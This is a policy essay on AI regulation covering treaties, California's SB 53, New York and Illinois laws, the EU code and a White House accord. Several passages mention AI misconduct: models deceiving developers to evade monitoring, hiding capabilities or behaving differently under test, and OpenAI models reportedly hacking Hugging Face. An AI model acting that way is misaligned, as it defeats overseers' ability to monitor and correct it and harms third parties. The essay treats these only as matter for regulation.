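The hotline came before a broader treaty, which fits Leicht's argument that governments are very unlikely to agree on meaningful limits before advanced AI causes visible trouble. The United States can regulate its own developers and needs little from other countries on AI. Checking compliance could require both great powers to give outsiders access to model weights and training processes, which they increasingly guard as strategic assets. Smaller countries have too little influence to force the issue.

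Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht cites a US plan to divide the world into three tiers and give only the first unlimited access to advanced chips. Governments in the lower tiers hardly protested, which he takes as evidence that their diplomats had not understood the stakes. Governments' priorities will change as they learn more, so treaty negotiations that begin with deepfakes and jobs may shift to weapons before anyone signs.

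He therefore expects leaders to react to crises by hurriedly making agreements on narrow subjects. He cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which halted a race to build battleships only after Britain could no longer afford it. He recommends preparing short, separable proposals and keeping them "in the drawer" until leaders need them.

In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues want governments to set up a global framework centred on the United Nations "at the earliest opportunity." They argue that AI's risks cross borders and that no country can contain them alone. They cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The database draws on news reports, so some of the increase may reflect greater press interest. The cross-border argument does not depend on the count, but it shows only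 that countries would benefit from an agreement, and Leicht objects that they won't make one.

Countries have sometimes agreed to ban weapons before they were widely used. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any state had stationed them there, and in 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers. But these weapons were not very useful to the states that gave them up, whereas governments expect advanced AI to bring them wealth and military power.

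Leicht's best recent example is the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, but it also supports the case for acting early. The agreement was narrow and responded to a known danger, as he says. But its inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments had founded in 1957. Training inspectors and developing trusted ways to examine a secret facility take longer than writing a treaty clause. The case for acting early is therefore stronger for inspection and communication systems than for limits on AI itself, and governments can build these systems without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

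Leicht concedes that hurried agreements can be bad, and cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning. A treaty made in reaction to a disaster would also come too late if the first disaster were a pandemic from an engineered virus.

### What people gain from slow procedures

Some of the time that legislators and diplomats take is wasted, as when a file waits months for a meeting, but some of it gives the people affected a chance to consent or object. In May 2023 the European Parliament wanted to let the Commission add whole areas to the AI Act's high-risk list without a new law. Emborg favoured this as a way to keep up with the technology, but acknowledged that it would weaken democratic legitimacy, because the Commission could act without active approval from Parliament or the Council. Either could still block a change. But a small firm that learns of the change afterwards has less chance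 to influence it than one that had two years to lobby its representatives.

A delay before rules apply also gives organisations time to prepare. A hospital that uses AI to sort patients may need a year to test the system, train staff and renegotiate its contract with the supplier. The AI Act's staged dates allowed for this preparation, but the postponement made it harder to plan. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal nine days before the old deadline, "at the very last minute", as the law firm Garrigues observed. Until then, companies had to either prepare for August 2026 or risk being unready if the bill did not pass in time.

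Stable requirements matter most when compliance takes a long-term investment. A company is more likely to build a testing laboratory if it expects to use the laboratory for ten years than if the requirement may be dropped within months.

Enforcement also takes time to build. Under the AI Act, a company that engages in a prohibited practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Officials can impose such a fine fairly only if the law defines the offence and the company can appeal to a court. There must also be an authority to enforce the law, and the postponement happened partly because countries were late to create their national authorities.

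A slow procedure can also make a promise believable. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), with the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once the houses are standing, protecting them is the better choice. People foresee this and build, and the government pays for defences it could have avoided if it had been unable to change its mind.

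Their main application was inflation, and a simple version of the argument, from later work by Robert Barro and David Gordon, fits in one line. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation people expect. Inflation is costly, but a surprise gives the economy a temporary boost worth b per unit, so the government's cost is

cost = π²/2 − b(π − πᵉ)

Once people have formed their expectations, the government minimises its cost by choosing π = b. People can work this out, so they expect b, and the surprise disappears. The government is left with inflation of b, no boost and a cost of b²/2. If it could bind itself to zero inflation, people would expect zero and the cost would be zero, so a fixed rule produces a better result than the freedom to choose the best policy each time.

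A company's promise to pause development if a model fails a test has a similar weakness. The promise is most valuable if rivals and governments believe it, because rivals might then make the same promise. But observers who know the company can rewrite its policy when pausing becomes costly will discount the promise from the start, even if its managers are sincere.

Kydland and Prescott concluded that policy rules should be difficult and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that new rules passed by Congress take effect only after two years. By this reasoning, a rule commits its maker for roughly as long as changing it would take. Anthropic changed its safety policy every four to six weeks in the spring and early summer of 2026. The EU took just over eight months to postpone its high-risk duties. That was unusually quick for an amendment, but still slow enough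 to give companies a firmer basis for planning than a policy like Anthropic's.

However, eight months was too short to make the original deadline credible. The AI Act's high-risk duties had the same problem as the flood plain. Legislators wanted companies to prepare for August 2026, but if many were unprepared as the date approached, postponing would look better than enforcing rules that few could meet. A company that foresaw this had less reason to spend money on preparing. Late standards gave legislators a genuine reason to move the date, but companies that prepared on time still bore costs that their slower competitors put off. If most of the standards are still missing in autumn 2027, companies will have good reason to expect another postponement.

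## Laws that hold AI companies to their own safety policies

A company can change its safety policy in weeks, so outsiders can't rely on it for long. Several legislatures have tried to make these policies more dependable without making them slow to change. Their laws require each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but let the company decide most of its content. When the company rewrites its framework, its legal duty changes too, without an amendment to the statute.

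California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the controversy led legislators in several states to put more weight on transparency and less on liability. Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A new bill, SB 53, drew on their work. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, less than nine months after it was introduced, and it has applied since January 2026.

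That is quick for a statute, probably because the bill left the hardest questions to the companies. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, much of the law codifies what major developers already claim to do.

### What California requires

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later retraining. All of them must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. Only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine only those companies.

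The framework deals with catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover a hiring tool that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants.

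A large developer must describe how it "approaches" ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches a threshold, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The law does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough, so a company could set a very high threshold and still comply.

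The company has to review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no waiting period, so a company could loosen a commitment and release a model under the new terms soon afterwards.

When a large developer releases a model, it must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

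Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
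- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the employee monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer with no safety duties who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

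A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its safety work or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue. The law makes an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not for breaking the framework. For the smallest company that must have a framework, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

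### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the bill, copies most of California's definitions but requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten topics. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, that can write further rules. The final version leaves out the outside audits and whistleblower protection that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

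Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes further than the other two laws by requiring an independent audit every year. The act itself (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result.

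The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and signing the EU's code of practice is one way to show that they comply. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, as Stelling and colleagues explain. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

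| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines under the AI Act from August 2026 |
| Models | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Those with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Framework | Describe approach to ten topics | Describe "in detail" how the company handles the same topics | Describe approach to the same topics | Meet set criteria, including defined risk levels |
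| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Describe any use of them | Describe any use of them | Annual audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No provision | Protected | Signatories promise not to retaliate |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

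Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Levi and colleagues see the laws as an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state-level model. A developer can write one framework for all three states, but it will need to be as detailed as New York requires, follow Illinois's audit rules and use the shorter reporting deadline.

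All three states rely on the same measure of computing power, which may cover the wrong models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models. A narrow one misses dangerous models, and SB 53's opening section acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

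### A first law that produces evidence

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey compares the three state laws and calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as intended to ease the evidence dilemma, in which legislators can act too early or too late, by producing evidence for later laws. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards, but they must disclose the evidence behind those safeguards so that officials can check it. The report calls the law a first step and says California should improve its ability to evaluate models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

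One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the group behind the California report and has since joined Anthropic, so they are partly defending their own design. Their argument is still a good answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because a mistaken disclosure rule does little damage. It makes companies spend some staff time on unnecessary reports, whereas requiring an unsuitable safeguard may lead them to neglect a better one.

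It is less clear whether SB 53 produces enough evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. The law's definitions help explain why. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer. A model that breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone may not meet any of them. Yet legislators would want this kind of warning before a worse attack.

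The information is also slow to reach the public. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is due in January 2027, 15 months after Newsom signed the bill. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. California officials will know more in the meantime, but SB 53 itself doesn't give them the right to test a model or inspect a company's records. Verification therefore depends heavily on whistleblowers, lawsuits and outsiders who read the published documents closely.

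### The incentive to promise less

If a company can be punished for breaking a promise, it may prefer not to make one, or to make one so vague that nobody can prove a breach. For example, a company could promise to give outside experts four weeks to test every model before release, or it could promise only to arrange outside testing "where appropriate."

Let q be the chance that the wait becomes expensive, for instance because a rival is about to launch a competing product. C is the cost of waiting, F the fine, and p the chance that the state proves a breach if the company releases the model without waiting. A company that cares only about money will wait if C is less than the expected penalty, p × F, and will otherwise break the promise. The average cost of making the promise is therefore

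q × min(C, p × F)

Assume waiting has a 20% chance of costing $20 million. The state can prove a breach half the time if the promise is precise, but only 5% of the time if it is vague.

| Fine | Wording | Expected penalty for a breach | What the company does | Average cost of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Precise | $500,000 | Releases the model | $100,000 |
| $1 million | Vague | $50,000 | Releases the model | $10,000 |
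| $100 million | Precise | $50 million | Waits | $4 million |
| $100 million | Vague | $5 million | Releases the model | $1 million |

With a fine of $1 million, the company breaks its promise whether the wording is precise or vague. Vague wording saves it only $90,000 on average, which may not be worth the extra criticism. With a fine of $100 million, the company keeps the precise promise, but vague wording saves it $3 million. A larger fine therefore makes precise promises more reliable, but it also gives companies more reason to avoid making them.

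These numbers are invented, and real companies have other motives. Hospitals and banks may prefer a supplier that makes firm commitments, and researchers may prefer to work for one. A company can also lose customers by breaking a promise. That loss works like part of F in the formula, so companies had some reason to be vague before any law applied. SB 53 limits vagueness to some extent, because a company must cover all ten topics and publicly justify any material change.

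Since SB 53 took effect, Anthropic and Microsoft have both loosened more commitments than they strengthened in their 2026 framework revisions, by Zhu's count. But OpenAI had done the same in April 2025, months before California passed the law, and so did Naver, a South Korean company that the law probably doesn't cover. Anthropic attributed its revision mainly to competition. The law may have encouraged vaguer promises, but these revisions don't show how much of the loosening was due to the law and how much to commercial pressure.

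### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute in February 2026 shows more directly how vague wording can protect a company. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

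The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing the model without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

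OpenAI also said, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, that the model had shown no long-range autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already scored highest in the world on tests of completing tasks autonomously. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the newer model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

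California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling has settled the dispute. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the Midas Project can't take the case to court itself. It therefore remains unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53, a question Stelling and colleagues raised.

The framework's unclear wording gave OpenAI a defence, though the case doesn't show that the company was unclear on purpose, and it wrote the framework before SB 53 became law. If courts accept such a defence easily, lawyers will advise other developers to leave room for interpretation. If courts instead interpreted ambiguous promises against the company that wrote them, as they often do with insurance policies, lawyers would advise developers to write more clearly.

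### What a framework could be required to contain

Legislators could also make vague wording less useful to companies by setting minimum requirements for what safety policies contain. A weak version would require a company to state, for each danger, which test result counts as a warning, what it will do in response, how soon it will act and who decides. A promise to "consider" a pause would not comply, but companies could still choose their own tests and responses.

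A strong version of such a law would also dictate what the safety policies must contain, for instance by requiring outside testing for biological weapons risks before every release. This would prevent a company from complying with a policy that is precise but requires very little. It would also bring back the pacing problem, because a test that suits this year's models may be useless for next year's.

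The EU code falls between these two versions. Signatories set their own risk levels, but the levels must be measurable, and signatories must explain which ones they accept and why. They may go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. New York could do something similar without a new statute, because its office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act. The office could define what describing a safeguard "in detail" requires and revise the definition as tests improve.

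Regulators could draw requirements from the best practices in existing frameworks, since companies could hardly call those requirements impossible. However, Stelling and colleagues scored most developers close to zero on searching for dangers that nobody has yet listed, so regulators would need another source for requirements on that. A legal minimum might also lead companies that now do more to cut back to what the law requires.

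Illinois's audits are a limited remedy. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports any material departure from the law's requirements and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. This makes it harder to hide a broken promise, but a company with weak commitments could still get an excellent audit because a vague framework is easy to follow. In the example above, an audit raises p much more for a precise promise than for a vague one, which makes vague wording more attractive unless the law also sets minimum content.

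The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois's ban on other financial ties may help, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The poorly checked carbon credits in Ostrom's article show what can happen when demand for certificates grows faster than the number of qualified people.

### Amodei's case for testing before release

Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, supported all three state laws, argued in June 2026 that disclosure is no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but couldn't tell what form they would take or how to test for them. It therefore supported transparency to gather evidence for a better law later.

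Amodei thinks it is time for that law. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability posed risks to banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He wants regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo outside tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency or government-supervised private organisations could run the tests. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to meet security standards and report incidents promptly.

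This would solve much of the problem with voluntary promises, because a company could no longer avoid a safeguard by wording its framework loosely. But the evidence is uneven across the four areas. Amodei cites real events for cybersecurity, but writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. His argument for waiting until the risks are clear therefore supports binding tests more strongly for cybersecurity than for the other three areas.

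The analogy with aviation is also weak because AI models are harder to test than aircraft. Engineers understand fairly well why wings crack and engines fail, and an aircraft doesn't behave differently because an inspector is watching. Testers have a poorer understanding of why AI models fail, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Even Anthropic's well-funded trial on biological weapons ended without a clear answer. An agency that blocked a release on such evidence would struggle to defend the decision in court, but if it waited for better evidence, it would block very few releases.

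Private testing carries its own risk. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Amodei's proposal is better because it would use outside testers, but the agency would still need enough skilled staff to notice when a tester missed something.

Strict rules may also favour the companies that ask for them. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and called for a tougher version in August 2026. Fortune (2026) cites an expert who thought the request might help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. The same suspicion applies to Anthropic, which can afford tests that a new rival might not be able to. A threshold based on computing power spares small companies at first, but a growing company would face the full cost just as it began to compete. This is a reason to keep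 the tests cheap and the testers independent, but it doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary.

Other critics think that both disclosure and testing laws focus too much on developers. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is just as important, and that developers can't be expected to do it alone. A bank that gives a well-tested model access to its payment system creates a risk that no pre-release test could fully assess. But a bank regulator can't stop someone from using a model to design a virus, so this argument supports adding rules for the industries that use AI while keeping those for developers.

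Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He also wants protection against political favouritism, because a government that can block a model could use that power to punish a company it dislikes.

He says less about delay, although he complains in the same essay that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through approval. Developers release new models every few months, so a testing law would need a rule for when testers run late. If the model has to stay off the market, a shortage of testers could cause a long pause that legislators didn't intend. If the company may release it anyway, the safeguard fails when the agency has the most models to test.

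## Where fast and slow controls conflict

Laws such as SB 53 are meant to make quick company policies and slow statutes support each other, but the two can conflict. A voluntary pledge can lead legislators to think they don't need a law. A national government can block state laws years before it passes its own. A number in a statute can become outdated as the technology changes, and requiring approval for every change can delay a repair.

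### The White House Accord and the Senate bill

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

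The Accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding", and it originally had no deadlines. The administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on some on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. It will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

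Earlier on the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a mandatory alternative by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

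| | White House Accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards | The companies, in regular meetings | A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Before release | Checks by the company and its auditor | Government access to the model at least 45 days before release |
| Incident reports | No deadline | 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |
| Legal force | None | Enforceable standards |

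The Accord probably did not stop Warner's bill. In mid-September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal wanted a vote on their own bill. But the next day, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of a law before the November elections as almost gone. By the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold had found that bipartisan AI safety talks in the Senate had stalled. Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the new board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted federal standards to deal with state laws as well. But one senator's objection shows little about how a majority would have voted.

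There is better evidence that the Accord gave other politicians a reason to wait. House Speaker Mike Johnson left the White House meeting without committing to any legislation, and instead praised the companies' "robust internal controls". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

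In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled this effect in pollution control, where companies clean up just enough that campaigning for a law isn't worth the effort. Suppose harm is 100 without safeguards and 40 under a law, and that the campaign costs its supporters 20. Campaigning gives them a net gain of 40. If companies first promise to cut harm to 59, a law would reduce it by only another 19, which is less than the campaign costs, so the supporters don't campaign.

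If the companies keep their promise, the public is slightly better off than with the law, because the total harm is 59, compared with a combined 60 for the law and the campaign. If the companies make only half of the promised cut, harm is 79.5. Supporters would then have good reason to campaign again, but they would first have to notice the shortfall. A pledge is therefore more likely to displace a useful law if outsiders can't check it.

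A pledge can also be a step towards a law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, and the following year California made this a legal duty for the largest developers. The Accord allows for something similar, acknowledging that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Its supporters disagree about whether that should happen. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei calls the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treats it as finished. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards an industry standard for self-regulation.

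The companies will have hired auditors and set up board committees by the time legislators return to the subject, so a law requiring both would add little to what they already do. But legislators also need to know what the auditors found, and none of the December dates is for publishing that. The administration has kept another voluntary arrangement confidential, the framework under which the government reviews frontier models. Congress can't discuss the framework's terms in public, so it can learn little from it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework.

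### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

The White House had tried voluntary commitments before. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight promises to President Biden. They agreed, for example, to test models before release, protect unreleased weights and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

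These scores measure evidence of compliance, not compliance itself. A company may guard its weights well but not say how, because a detailed description could help a thief. Some of the 16 companies, such as Palantir, do not train frontier models, so certain promises mattered less for them. Still, after two years, outsiders could not tell whether most of these companies had kept the promise about weights. An auditor could solve this by inspecting the security in private and publishing only a verdict, which is a good argument for the Accord's third layer.

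The 2023 commitments did not prevent binding rules. The companies intended them to last until regulation covered much the same issues. Three months later, they led to an executive order in which Biden required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. But a new president could revoke that order without Congress, and Trump did so in January 2025, before Congress had passed an equivalent law.

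Legislators can limit the risk of displacement by continuing to work on a bill while companies carry out a pledge. Warner has said he will keep pushing his bill. However, if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, days after the companies are due to hire their auditors, it will lapse and he will have to start again.

### Blocking state laws before a federal law exists

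Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further, or it can set a single standard that states may not exceed. It can also bar states from regulating something that it has not regulated itself, which leaves no rule in place until Congress passes one.

The House of Representatives voted for something close to this in May 2025, a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. A president can't cancel a state law alone, so the order's effect depends on judges, on the conditions that agencies can attach to funding, and ultimately on Congress.

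The White House (2026) then proposed a national policy framework for AI, but Congress has not enacted it. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a broader deal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would have given developers a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. The talks stalled two weeks later. As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

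Cruz's complaint about a "patchwork of state laws" has some merit. A developer normally releases the same model across the country, so the strictest large state may in effect decide the rules for people who can't vote there. Complying with many laws also costs a small company proportionately more than a large one. The federal government can judge some dangers better because it has classified information about foreign hackers and weapons programmes that state agencies lack. Supporters of preemption also fear that many separate rules would slow American companies competing with China.

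Opponents reply that Congress may not pass a federal law. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen. Every other state had followed by 2018, but Congress still has not passed a general law on the subject. If Congress had blocked state laws in 2002 while it worked on a federal one, most Americans would have had no general right to be told about such thefts for more than two decades.

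A federal law can also weaken protection when it arrives. In 2003 California passed a law requiring companies to get people's consent before emailing them advertising. Before it took effect, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which overrode most of it and let companies send these emails until the recipient asked them to stop. There was no gap between the two laws, but Californians got a weaker rule than their legislature had chosen.

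The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier safety, where one framework can largely satisfy all three state laws, than for laws on hiring, insurance or chatbots for children, where states have taken quite different approaches.

The best reply to both sides is to preempt a state duty only while a federal duty covering the same danger is in force. If a court struck down the federal duty, the state duty would return. Companies would eventually get a single rule, and the public would keep the state rules until then. This doesn't settle how strict the federal duty should be, which is what much of the argument is about.

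The Clean Air Act offers a compromise on strictness. It lets California set its own vehicle emission standards if the federal government grants a waiver. Other states can adopt California's standards but can't write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. This arrangement let California experiment for decades, but it depends on federal permission, which may not last. Congress voted to cancel three of the state's waivers in 2025.

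### Training compute as a legal threshold

Legislators often decide which AI models to regulate by the number of calculations used in training, or training compute. For a typical language model it is roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (its weights) on 20 trillion tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for presuming a systemic risk, but about an eighth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the state laws.

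This measure is popular because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it roughly against the size of a data centre. It also means the law does not affect universities and small firms, since only a few rich companies can reach the threshold.

However, the amount of compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that this amount halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the requirement falls to an eighth in two years. The example above, which the state laws would not cover, could then match an earlier model trained with 10²⁶ operations.

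Computing power used after training weakens the threshold further. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have greatly improved models' performance in mathematics, science and software by letting them work through intermediate steps before answering. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so the example model needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for a thousand-token answer. If it works through a million tokens first, it uses about a thousand times as many operations and may solve a much harder problem, but its training compute, and so its legal status, stays the same.

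Villalobos and Atkinson, in *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), estimated that for some tasks a developer could train with about a tenth of the compute if it used 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer. A company serving millions of people might not be able to afford that, but a criminal group that needs one good answer easily could. The training-compute threshold is therefore least reliable for some of the misuse legislators fear most.

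The line between training and answering is also not always clear. Developers often have a model attempt a problem many times and then train it on the successful attempts. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count the computing used to generate training data this way as part of training, but a statute drafted without this method in mind may leave the question open to dispute.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. When EU negotiators chose 10²⁵ in December 2023, very few models were above it. By mid-2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had counted more than 30. As hardware gets cheaper, ordinary products will pass the threshold without being especially dangerous for their time.

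The EU can correct its threshold faster than California, where any change has to pass the legislature. The European Commission may change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. It can also apply the rules to a particular model below the threshold, for example because of how many businesses use it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later revoked, made changes even easier by letting the Secretary of Commerce revise its threshold without a vote.

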